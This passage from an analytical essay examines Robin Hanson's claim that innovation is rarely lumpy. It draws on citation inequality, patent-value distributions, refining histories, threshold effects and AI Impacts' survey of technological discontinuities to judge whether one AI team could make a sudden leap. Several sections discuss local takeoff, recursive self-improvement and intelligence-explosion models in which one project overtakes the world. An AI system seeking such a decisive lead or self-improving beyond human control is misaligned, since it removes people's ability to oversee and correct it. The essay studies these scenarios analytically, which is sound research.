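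Hanson said he would want clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields before believing this. The strict form of the idea is hard to believe, since it would require researchers to ignore how much better one advance is than another. In a weaker and more plausible form, citations rise with the size of an advance, but too slowly to show the full gap between a good result and a revolutionary one. This could happen because researchers who propose a new method usually compare it with the best existing one, and they cite that method whether it beat its predecessor by a little or a lot.

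Citation data can't settle this, because the dispute is about what citations measure. The same problem arises with fields that deviate from the common curve. Waltman and colleagues suggest that some may do so because their papers really do differ more in impact, with a few highly influential papers and many minor ones. Only an independent measure of the size of advances would show who is right. Three days after the note on ranks, Hanson added that data on patent value and patent citations might be more directly relevant.

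### Advances that nobody publishes

Readers of Hanson's post also objected that citations miss whatever firms keep secret. They argued that almost none of the progress in computer science happens at universities, and that a company with a big discovery has every reason to hide it from competitors. They compared this to nuclear warheads, where nobody would expect journals to report the latest advances in miniaturisation. Readers also suggested that the curve looks the same in every field because universities produce most citations in all of them.

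Hanson replied that people who call machine learning lumpy point to published results, so there must be enough published results to test the claim. This answers Yudkowsky's evidence well, since DeepMind published its work on AlphaGo Zero. Company researchers also published the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Critics can't use secret advances as evidence of lumpiness, because nobody outside the firms can say whether those advances were large.

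The reply is weaker against the scenario at issue, in which a team makes a large advance and keeps it secret. If firms publish their modest improvements and withhold their largest ones, the published record will look smooth however lumpy the research is. Citation data can therefore be evidence against the claim that published machine learning research has been unusually lumpy, but they can't rule out a large unpublished advance.

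### The test on machine learning

Nobody appears to have published the test Hanson proposed. It would involve dividing each machine-learning paper's citation count by the average for its year, then comparing the results with other fields over the same number of years and in the same database. Several studies have done something similar, and most of them suggest that citations are more unequal than the common curve implies.

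*Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers 60,406 papers from seven AI conferences held between 2014 and 2024. It measures citation inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few papers have nearly all of them. The yearly values were between 0.6 and 0.8, and NeurIPS was often among the most unequal. At most conferences, inequality was lowest around 2019 to 2021 and then rose again.

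A lognormal with sigma squared 1.3 has a Gini coefficient of 0.58. If the conference data were lognormal, 0.6 would correspond to a sigma squared of 1.4 and 0.8 to one of 3.3, so the top 1% of papers would hold between 13% and 30% of citations. But the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, for several reasons:

- The conference figures include uncited papers, which raise the coefficient. If half the papers in a set have no citations and the rest follow the lognormal, the coefficient goes from 0.58 to 0.79. Nearly half of the 2024 papers at IJCAI, one of the seven conferences, had no citations in the study's one-year window.
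- A one-year window gives small counts, in which luck matters more. Radicchi and colleagues mostly counted citations over many years.
- Conferences select their papers, whereas a field includes everything its journals print. This could move the coefficient in either direction.
- The conference study used Semantic Scholar, supplemented by OpenAlex, instead of the Web of Science.

The conference study also has no other field for comparison, but its totals hint that citations to ICLR papers are more skewed than the lognormal with sigma squared 1.3. The papers averaged 230 citations, 6.6 times the median of 35, while the lognormal gives a ratio of 1.9. Pooling ten years of papers inflates the ratio, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. But to explain the whole gap, the typical count would have to vary between years by a factor of nearly five in either direction (at one standard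 deviation), which seems like a lot.

Tracking change over time within one database avoids some of these problems. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. The Gini coefficient of citations within each year stayed flat at about 0.60, then rose after 2017 to a peak of 0.69 before easing slightly. If citations were lognormally distributed, that rise would increase the top 1% of papers' share of citations from about 13% to about 19%. The rise began with the Transformer, and AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55% over the same period. No similar rise followed the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, although the citation data before that year are limited.

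This is the best available evidence that something changed at about the time Hanson wrote. He expected recent machine learning to be not much lumpier than most fields have been, and citations in computer science have since become noticeably more unequal. But the study covers all of computer science and doesn't report the same measure for other sciences, which may have changed too. The coefficient would also rise if many new researchers cited the same few papers, even if the underlying advances were no larger than before.

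*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that, among papers that use AI in other sciences, the top 20% receive about 80% of citations and the top half about 95%. The lognormal with sigma squared 1.3 gives 62% and 87%, and matching the reported figures requires a sigma squared of about 2.8. In every field examined, citations were more unequally distributed among AI papers than among other papers. Most of these AI papers are by scientists who apply AI rather than invent it, so their citations show how unevenly other scientists take up AI-based work.

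## What patent values and industrial histories show

In a note of 27 March 2018 on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked whether the distributions of patent values and patent citations vary by topic, and whether they are more unequal in computer science, AI or machine learning. Patent values have an advantage over citations to papers because they are sums of money. They can show that one invention is worth a thousand times as much as another, whereas citations might only reflect which ranks higher. Patent values are also much more unequal than citations, which counts against the general claim. The best evidence for that claim comes from histories of particular industries.

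### How economists value a patent

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years. Owners rarely sell patents at a public price, so economists have to estimate what they are worth. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024) describe four main methods in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation*.

Some researchers ask owners or inventors what a patent is worth. One European survey asked inventors for the lowest price at which the owner would have sold the patent on the day of the grant, and about 68% of the answers were below €1 million. The answers are subjective and depend on the wording of the question.

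Many countries charge owners a fee to keep a patent in force. An owner who stops paying probably thinks the patent is worth less than the fee. Renewal data are therefore useful for estimating the value of low-value patents, but they can't distinguish a patent worth a million dollars from one worth a billion, because owners will renew both. Renewal studies have to assume a shape for the top of the distribution, which is the part that matters most for judging how lumpy innovation is.

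Researchers estimate each patent's monetary value from how the firm's share price moves in the days after it receives the patent. This works only for listed firms, and share prices also move for many other reasons.

Researchers count how many later patents cite a patent, which measures its technical influence more than its commercial value. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, give the example of an IBM patent on reserving a place in the queue for an aeroplane toilet. It received 21 citations, which put it in the top 20% for its year, but IBM let it lapse.

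The first three methods estimate what a patent is worth to its owner. That value excludes benefits to customers and imitators but includes profits from blocking competitors, so a patent on a small technical advance can be very valuable. All four methods also miss inventions that nobody patents. Kogan and colleagues studied 15,787 listed American firms, after leaving out banks, utilities and industries that never patent, and only 5,801 had filed at least one patent.

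### How much the top tenth holds

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight data sets on the returns to inventions and innovations. The top 10% of each set captured between 48% and 93% of the returns. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, give the details. Their largest effort was a survey of the owners of patents filed in Germany in 1977 and renewed until they expired in 1995. They also collected data on university royalties, returns on venture-capital investments, share prices of young technology companies, and profits from new drugs. They estimated the tail exponent from roughly the most valuable quarter of each set, or from a smaller group where the data were less detailed.

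| Data set | Cases | Top 10% hold | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent royalties at six US universities, 1991–94 | 350–466 a year | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Patents of German origin | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| Patents of US origin, filed in Germany | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent royalties | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Start-ups, first sample | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Start-ups, second sample | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
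| Technology companies after their stock-market launch | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

In the lognormal distribution that fits citations to papers, the top 10% of papers receive 44% of the citations. The drugs are only slightly more unequal, but the patents are far more unequal. If the Harvard royalties follow a lognormal, the top 1% account for about 48% of the total, the same share as in the earlier case where a paper's importance rises with the square of its citations.

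The survey probably understates the inequality among all patents, because it covers only those their owners renewed to full term. Including the patents that lapsed early would add many cases but little value, so the top 10% of the larger set would hold an even higher share.

### Does a wider collection dilute the largest invention?

Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, compared the tails of patent values and patent citations. They took values from Dutch and British surveys and Harvard's licence income, and citations from large sets of European and American patents and a small set on CT scanners. They concluded that the distributions look lognormal overall but have fatter tails. The tail exponent was between 3 and 5 for citations and about 0.6 to 1 for values.

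That gap matters for Hanson's argument about scope, because with a tail exponent below 1, widening a collection no longer shrinks its largest item's share of the total. At an exponent of 0.7, the largest invention would hold around 30% or more of the total, whether the collection has a thousand inventions or a million. Scherer and Harhoff draw a related lesson for governments that fund research, writing that substantial variation remains even in a portfolio of many projects.

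But these samples are too small to establish that the tail has this shape. In *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel tested three curves on the high-value German patents, and the lognormal fitted best. Over a limited range, a very wide lognormal can look like a power law with an exponent below 1. A lognormal with a sigma squared of 6, which matches the 88% of value held by the top 10% of German patents, has a local exponent that rises from 0.7 where its top 10% begins to 1.1 where its top 1% begins and 1.4 where its top 0.1% begins. The exponent measured for the 81 most valuable German patents, 0.87, is within that range.

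The largest invention's share of total value depends heavily on the choice of curve. Under this lognormal, the most valuable of 10,000 inventions typically holds about 6% of the total, and the most valuable of a million holds about 0.7%. The share still shrinks as the number of inventions grows, but much more slowly than with citations, where the most cited of 10,000 papers holds 0.4% of the total. Only a much larger sample of very valuable patents could show whether 0.7% or 30% is closer to the truth for a million inventions.

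### How the big winners became big

Scherer and colleagues also tried to explain these unequal rewards. One possibility is that projects start out about equally promising and the differences come from luck. Earlier research on 16 companies had found that a project had a 57% chance of meeting its technical goals, then a 65% chance of reaching the market, then a 74% chance of earning an adequate return, for an overall success rate of 27%. Scherer and colleagues simulated projects with equal profit potential, multiplying each project's potential by odds drawn at random around these three averages. The top 10% of projects got only 24% of the profits. More detailed simulations suggested that the opportunities themselves differ greatly in size, which counts against the general claim.

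The researchers imagined investing $1,000 in each of 110 young technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986, keeping the money in a market index until each company's stock was listed. By the end of 1995 the investments were worth $534,580, and three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, accounted for 39% of that.

This inequality took years to develop. The tail exponent for the top quarter of the surviving companies, with Microsoft added, fell from 1.25 at the end of 1987 to 0.72 in 1995. Monthly changes in share price looked mostly like random percentage gains and losses, which eventually compound into something like a lognormal distribution. The Adobe investment grew 78-fold over 13 years, an average gain of just under 3% a month. A company can therefore end up with a very large share of the total without a sudden jump.

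Share prices reflect investors' expectations, though, and sales can rise smoothly after a sudden technical breakthrough. The price histories show that a very unequal outcome doesn't require a sudden rise in value, but they don't show how suddenly the underlying technology improved.

### What stock prices add

Kogan and colleagues applied the stock-market method to 1.8 million patents granted to listed American firms between 1926 and 2010. The patent office issues patents on Tuesdays, so they took each firm's return over the next three days and subtracted the market's return. They used a statistical model to remove as much unrelated news as possible, multiplied the result by the firm's market value, and divided it among the patents the firm received that day. They also scaled the values up, because investors already expect many applications to succeed. One example is a 2001 Amazon patent on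 using shopping carts to generate recommendations. Amazon's shares rose 34% in the two days after the announcement, adding $900 million to its market value.

The median patent in their data was worth $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, the average was $10.4 million, and the 99th percentile was $121 million. These numbers fit a lognormal distribution with a sigma squared of about 2.3 to 2.4, in which the top 1% of patents would hold about 21% of the total value. Patent values in this data are more unequal than citations to papers, but much less unequal than the values in the owner surveys and royalties.

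This figure is hard to use for two reasons. Arora and colleagues show that the statistical model pulls the estimates toward the average, so it undervalues the best patents, overvalues the worst and understates the skew. The second problem has the opposite effect, because much of the spread comes from differences between firms. A patent can look very valuable mainly because a very large company owns it. A patent at the 99th percentile was worth 38 times as much as the median patent in dollars, but only about four times as much as a percentage of the firm's market value. Citations, technology class and year together explain 21% of the variation in the estimates, and adding the firm's market value raises this to 71%.

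Patent citations are a poor stand-in for value. Doubling a patent's citation count plus one (the one is added to include uncited patents) is associated with a value at most about 13% higher. Hanson was therefore right to ask about citations and value separately.

### Computing and AI patents

Patent values seem to vary by topic, which was Hanson's first question. *Valuation of patents in emerging economies* (2022) used renewals to value Indian patents and found that values were most skewed in chemicals and least skewed in electrical technology. *Inequality of innovation*, based on two surveys of Dutch firms, found that returns were more concentrated for more novel innovations.

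Nobody appears to have answered his second question directly. Several recent studies compare the average values of AI patents and other patents, but averages don't show how unequal the values are. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to identify AI patents and found 876,668 in the United States between 1976 and 2023. On average, these were worth more than other patents in every subfield of AI they examined, and the same was true in China. Srinivasan (2024), in *The Value of AI Innovations*, reports that AI patents were worth 9% more and received 26% more citations than other patents in the same technology class and industry group. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms*, found a 6% premium outside the IT industry.

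Arora and colleagues warn against using Kogan's estimates for comparisons of this kind. The method assumes that all of a firm's patents in a given year come from the same distribution, so it understates real differences between groups. It also gives higher values to the patents of firms with more volatile share prices, which could inflate the gap between technology companies and the rest.

The closest evidence on lumpiness comes from *Does Corporate Production of AI Innovation Create Value?* (Ahmadi, Kecskés and colleagues, 2023). It uses an existing measure under which a patent is a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. About 60% of AI patents were breakthroughs in the 1990s. By the early 2010s the share had fallen to about 25%, roughly four times the rate for other patents.

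This result may not mean that AI has unusually many big inventions. If a quarter of all patents in a field are breakthroughs, they can't each account for a large share of its progress, and a new field will naturally have many patents that resemble later ones more than earlier ones. The AI label is also unreliable, because Ahmadi and colleagues identified AI patents with the US patent office's classifier, and Fang and colleagues report that only about 40% of the patents it labels as AI really are. Mahmud, Nguyen and Nguyen cite research that found nearly the opposite, that AI patents are more incremental than comparable IT patents. Both findings may be correct, since one compares AI with all other technology and the other only with IT.

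Fang and colleagues found that the share of AI patents held by the top 1% of American patent owners rose from the early 1990s to a peak of just over 50% in the mid-2010s, while the equivalent share for other patents stayed fairly stable. This bears on whether a few firms might dominate, though the measure is based on the number of patents, not their value. The top 1% also came to include more firms as the field grew, and the share held by the ten largest owners fell slightly after about 2016.

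### Improvements after the invention

Studies of industrial costs suggest the opposite. In 1942 the oil industry introduced fluid catalytic cracking, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol by passing it over a fine powder that behaves like a liquid. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* reports that it was no more profitable at first than the processes refiners already used. Its potential emerged over the next fifty years through many improvements, none of which matched the original idea.

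The economist John Enos had found a similar pattern in refining in 1958. Introducing a new process cut costs by about 1.5% a year on average, and later improvements to it cut them by about 4.5% a year. Samuel Hollander's 1965 study of DuPont's rayon plants, *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, traced the fall in unit costs to particular technical changes and found that minor changes together saved more than major ones.

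These are established process industries, where engineers can measure costs precisely and a plant runs for decades, so they may be unusually favourable to gradual improvement. In *How Destructive Is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) studied a much wider range of industries, using employment records for American private businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. They distinguished three sources of productivity growth: firms improving their own products, firms taking over a competitor's product with a better version, and firms creating entirely new products. Most growth seemed to come from existing firms, and improving their own products seemed to matter more than taking over competitors' products.

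They inferred this from employment records. If firms constantly displaced one another, many would grow or shrink dramatically, and the records contain too few such cases. This supports the general claim only indirectly, because an existing firm can also make a huge improvement to its own product. Still, if large innovations regularly transformed competition, employment changes should be more extreme than those in the records.

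Kogan and colleagues found similarly modest differences in firm growth. When the value of a firm's new patents, relative to its size, rises by one standard deviation, the firm grows by an extra 2.5% to 4.6% over five years. They capped the most extreme 1% of values before calculating this, so the estimate describes ordinary innovation better than the rare cases that might give one firm a huge lead.

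### What counts as one innovation

The studies conflict partly because they count different things. Scherer and colleagues found that values were most concentrated among patents, which cover the narrowest pieces of technology, and least concentrated among drugs. Several patents often protect one drug, so counting by drug adds valuable and worthless patents together. The drug figures may also understate how concentrated the values are, because the researchers applied the same profit margin to every drug, and bestsellers probably earn higher margins. Arora and colleagues note that when a product depends on many patents, it isn't clear how to assign value to any one of them.

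Even with an agreed unit, the same history can look lumpy or smooth depending on how one assigns credit. Suppose a new process costs as much to run as the old one, and engineers then make 50 improvements that each cut the remaining cost by 2%. Costs fall by 64% in total, and a cost historian would conclude that all the gains came from small improvements.

Suppose instead that the improvements work only with the new process. Without the original invention, the industry would lose the entire 64% saving. Without any one improvement, final costs would be only 2% higher. The original patent would be extremely valuable because nobody could use the improvements without licensing it, while most of the later patents would be worth little. An economist who studied the patents would conclude that almost all the value came from one invention. Both descriptions are accurate. Stock prices would increase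 the gap between the original patent and the later ones, because investors who foresaw the 50 improvements would include their value in the original patent on the day it was granted.

Many improvements also never become patents. Operators adjust temperatures or rearrange equipment, and patent studies don't include the savings. If patents cover half of the gains in an industry and the top 10% of patents hold 88% of the patented value, that top 10% accounts for 44% of all gains. The general claim could then be true of the industry even though it is false of its patents. Nobody knows what share of the gains from innovation in general is patented.

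The general claim is wrong about how value is divided among patented inventions, or at best true only of the drugs in the table, where the top 10% held about half. The industrial histories do support it well as a claim about how gains arrive over time. Hanson needs the claim about gains over time to show that AI capability rises gradually, and something closer to the claim about value to show that one insight can't be worth far more than the rest.

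The refining example also shows when a valuable invention could give its inventor a lead. The inventor profits from other people's improvements because patent law lets the inventor charge for the underlying process. To get the same advantage, a lab with a new AI design would have to patent it or keep it secret, and only the lab's own staff and machines could improve a secret design.

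## Whether many small contributions rule out a sudden jump

Suppose a machine needs all ten of its parts to run. Ten teams each publish one part, and other researchers cite the ten papers equally often. The citations are not lumpy at all, since each paper receives a tenth of them, but the machine does nothing after nine papers and works fully after ten. Hanson infers from the small size of most contributions that capability will rise gradually, and that inference fails here. Conversely, a very large idea can raise performance a little at a time.

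### Parts that work only together

Issa Rice's *Lumpiness* distinguishes two ways AI could depend on many small insights. Each insight might make the system a little better, or the system might hardly improve until the last one arrives, like a machine missing a gear. Rice thought Hanson had only the first possibility in mind. A reader of Hanson's 2018 post gave the atomic bomb as an example of the second, because many small improvements added nothing to the yield until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

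Most systems probably fall somewhere in between. In a task with ten steps, where one mistake spoils the result, a system that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A system's skill at single steps may improve steadily for years while its success at the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply.

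Researchers have disagreed about a similar pattern in language models, in which some abilities seem to be absent from small models and then appear suddenly above a certain size. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that these jumps come from the choice of measure. An exact-match score gives no credit for a nearly right answer. If researchers measure the probability that the model assigns to each correct piece of text, the curve is smooth. Someone who tracks the smooth measure can foresee the jump more easily, but a user who needs the whole answer to be right still sees a jump.

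Single abilities can also arrive suddenly while overall performance improves smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simple model in which a system learns separate skills one by one, starting with those it needs most often. Its error is the combined frequency of the skills it still lacks. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, each needed with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank. Learning the 100th skill then cuts the total error by only 0.13 percentage points, although the skill itself goes from absent to complete. This supports Hanson's argument that lumps in narrow areas add up to smooth progress over a wide one. However, if one missing part holds back all 1,000 skills, they arrive together.

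Thresholds might also matter less than they seem to for an economic reason. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* imagines that guns became 100 times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly 100 times as much on each gun to reach that speed, so they would reach it early, while it was still very expensive. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would not, because buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price. AI Impacts offers this as a theoretical argument, with nuclear weapons as the one case that seems to fit. The argument also assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. Builders of the ten-part machine may not know how many parts are missing, and then they can't tell how much the next one is worth.

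### Large ideas that take effect slowly

Hanson's view that big insights need many small ones before they work describes the same dependence between parts as the bomb example. But his example in the interview with AI Impacts was locomotives, and an early locomotive without its later refinements still pulls a train, whereas an incomplete bomb doesn't explode. He recalled a graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, by speed or energy efficiency, in which the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement.

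A large idea can therefore produce smooth growth in performance. Suppose a new design could eventually make a system ten times better, but only after 50 refinements that each improve performance by the same percentage. Each refinement then adds 4.7%, and at five refinements a year performance grows by 26% a year for a decade. There is no sudden jump, even though every later gain depends on the original idea, as with catalytic cracking.

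In such cases the idea changes the rate of progress. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies, book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.

A gradual rise can still give one team a big lead. If only one team had the design in the example and its rivals made no progress, after three years it would be twice as good as they were. But rivals would have those three years to copy the design or find their own, which they would not have if the whole gain came at once. Smooth progress therefore makes a lead harder to keep.

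### Averaging across contributions

When a total is the sum of many independent contributions, good and bad luck mostly cancel. If contributions follow a lognormal distribution, the standard deviation of a total of $n$ of them, as a fraction of the average total, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{e^{\sigma^2}-1}{n}}$$

With the sigma squared of 1.3 that fits citations, a total of 100 contributions a year varies by about 16%, and a total of 10 varies by about 52%. (The earlier figure of 19% for 100 steps was higher because it also allowed the steps to arrive at random times.) The spreads that fit patent values give much less stable totals:

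| Distribution of contributions | 10 a year | 100 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to papers, sigma squared 1.3 | 52% | 16% | 1.6% |
| Patents valued from share prices, sigma squared 2.35 | 97% | 31% | 3.1% |
| High-value German patents, sigma squared 6 | 634% | 201% | 20% |

The total of about 15,000 contributions as unequal as the German patents would be only as steady as the total of 100 contributions as unequal as citations. Power-law tails average out even more slowly. Multiplying the number of contributions by 100 cuts the relative variation in the total by a factor of 10 under any lognormal, but by only about 4.6 under a power law with alpha 1.5 and 2.2 with alpha 1.2.

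Carl Shulman made a general version of this argument in a 2021 online discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. (Paul Christiano, who studies AI alignment, expects AI progress to be fairly continuous, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, mostly explained his view.) Shulman said that when thousands or millions of people contribute, the law of large numbers holds as a first approximation, because the ideas explored so far, including in computer science, are not too lumpy. He therefore heavily discounted the probability that someone will reach human-level AI through one enormous algorithmic leap.

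The law of large numbers requires contributions to be roughly independent, and the ten-part machine violates that condition completely. Milder dependence also matters. If every pair of contributions has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they all benefit from the same new tool, the total of 100 contributions varies by about 54%. Adding more contributions never reduces that variation below 52%, so the total of a million slightly correlated contributions is no steadier than the total of ten independent ones.

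Shulman's remark is also about everyone's contributions combined, while a local takeoff depends on one team's. Suppose ten teams each make ten contributions a year, with sizes that follow the citation curve, and share nothing. After one year, the luckiest team will typically have made nearly twice as much progress as the average team, which puts it almost a year ahead. After ten years, the luckiest team's total will be only about 27% above the average, but that is a lead of 2.7 years. The lead in years keeps growing, roughly with the square root of time, even as it shrinks as a percentage.

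So a whole field can progress smoothly even if there are large gaps between secretive teams. In practice teams publish, copy one another and hire one another's staff, and Hanson observed in *Foom Update*, a 2022 post, that the best AI systems were not much better than the second- and third-best. A lead of two or three years at an ordinary pace is also far short of a local takeoff, though it becomes much more dangerous if progress speeds up sharply while one team is ahead.

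### Advances that feed on themselves

Readers of Hanson's 2018 post objected that AI differs from other technologies because it can improve itself. One argued that some small lump would grow into the largest lump ever. Another suggested that self-improvement begins only past a certain threshold, in which case ordinary citation data would show only that AI research had not reached it yet. Hanson replied that an advance that allows more self-improvement is a larger lump. He added that people who cite AlphaGo Zero as evidence are claiming that AI has already crossed such a threshold.

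Hanson's first reply makes his claim that a local takeoff requires an unusual lump true by definition. If the size of an advance includes everything that follows from it, then any advance that sets off a takeoff was a huge lump, however modest it looked when it came out. But citation counts and patent values could then no longer support his expectation that such lumps are rare, because almost none of the innovations they measure could improve themselves.

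The claim becomes testable again if analysts measure an advance by its immediate effect and measure the feedback separately. Suppose an advance makes an AI system 5% better at research, and each 1% gain lets the system find a further gain of $f$ percent. The total gain is then 5% divided by $1-f$, which is 10% if $f$ is 0.5 and 50% if $f$ is 0.9. If $f$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. In this model $f$ describes the research process and is the same for every advance, so feedback multiplies all contributions alike and leaves their top shares unchanged. Progress could therefore explode even if no single advance were unusually large.

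Economists have proposed measurable versions of this condition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as AI progress that keeps raising its own growth rate while other inputs stay fixed. Better AI helps research in two ways, by getting more out of the same computers and by taking over tasks that only humans could do. An explosion follows only if the smaller of these two effects outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

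*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the balance with a single number, $r$, the returns to research effort. Once AI has fully automated AI research, progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill estimated $r$ from past progress in three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates favour acceleration, though the data are limited and the models are simple.

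Computing power might still hold research back. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that this objection depends on whether computing power and intellectual labour are complements, meaning that, as with the ten-part machine, plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. The evidence is mixed. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the available data suggest that software alone could not set off an explosion if experiments need computing power in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

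Hanson's own work partly supports the objection. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* he argued that innovation is smooth at the largest scales but that meta-innovation, meaning improvement in how people innovate, is very lumpy. He counted four great lumps: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. The last three each sped up growth by a factor of 60 to 240, in less time than the economy had previously taken to double. He thought one final key change probably caused each lump, though that change may have had to wait for several earlier ones. AI that does AI research looks like a meta-innovation, so by Hanson's account it belongs to a class of innovations where lumps are normal.

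He expects a new meta-innovation to speed up the whole economy, so he doesn't conclude that one team will take over. In 2014, in reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he made the related point that feedback lets one project overtake the world only if that feedback is much stronger inside the project than outside. This seems to be his best answer to the self-improvement objection, but it depends on how much rivals share and how similar their tools are, which have little to do with lumpiness.

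*Foom Update* adds that the AI systems of 2022 had done essentially no self-improvement. That is now out of date, because AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Shulman had already forecast in 2021 that AI's contributions to its own hardware and software would accelerate progress wildly, and he thought this would not require a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment.

### Jumps in the historical record

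A more direct test is to look for jumps in capability itself, as AI Impacts did for past technologies. The team collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly, some from questions on social media and a bounty, and others from image searches for abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). The researchers then chose measures, such as the height of the tallest building, and gathered the record at each date. Katja Grace, one of the AI Impacts researchers, described the results in a separate post.

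The researchers measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and records had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years. They counted a jump of at least 100 years as large, and called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

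*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten or more years' progress. There were 88 such jumps in all, 39 of them large. Only 14 of the large jumps were also robust, and these came from ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

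On average, large robust jumps made up 1.4% of the data points in a trend but 14% of its progress. In the lognormal that fits citations, the top 1.4% of items hold almost exactly the same share of the total. The match could be a coincidence, since a new record may combine many innovations. Still, a trend can apparently be about as lumpy as citations and contain jumps equal to a century or more of progress.

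AI Impacts found about one large robust jump per trend per 1,000 years. If progress were the sum of independent contributions whose sizes follow the citation curve, a jump of 100 years' progress would happen only about once in half a million years with one contribution a year, and about once in 1,000 years with one every 20 years. So either very few contributions affect each record, or their sizes vary more than citations do, or thresholds turn steady progress into jumps.

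Grace found good examples of thresholds. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes got faster over the next sixteen years as their range grew, so the first non-stop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner's and raised the transatlantic speed record by all of that progress at once.

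Missiles are an even clearer case. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first missile with enough range was bound to be much faster than aeroplanes. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted this. A jump in a broad AI ability may likewise be predictable if the skills it depends on visibly improve first.

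The survey's researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their rates are roughly an upper bound for technology in general. But they left out cases in which a measure rises from zero for the first time, and their method doesn't count a jump when a trend stalls for a century and then catches up all at once. The survey would miss the ten-part machine for one of these reasons. The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which accelerates towards infinity and fits Royal Navy ships better.

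Jumps were also much more common in measures that few people cared about directly. AI Impacts classed 16 measures as product features, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six measures closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3 jumps each, none of them large. The Great Eastern lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was a poor weapon. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but perhaps no cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. This pattern fits the argument about guns and bullet speed, and it gives Hanson some support, because his argument is mostly about economic value.

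Progress often stayed fast after a jump. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as at least one of the changes. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace noticed this pattern quickly and recommended checking it. If it holds, a team that makes a jump may also be the first to progress at the faster rate.

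Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that greatly reduced errors in image recognition, was a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend was only two years long.

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky rejected the approach, comparing it to measuring how high different species fly to judge whether one will ever leave the atmosphere. His colleague Rob Bensinger asked why the length of bridges should bear on whether an efficient algorithm for human-level reasoning exists. Cotra answered that the survey is about how often someone finds a trick that greatly improves a technology many people are already working hard on. She said that, on Christiano's view, the first aeroplane did not suddenly reduce the cost of travelling a mile, which many people were trying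 to lower.

Cotra's answer works if many well-funded teams are already trying to improve the measures that will matter for AI. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger if a decisive ability is one that nobody has been measuring, as flight was for shipping companies in 1903.

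## Whether AI research could be an exception

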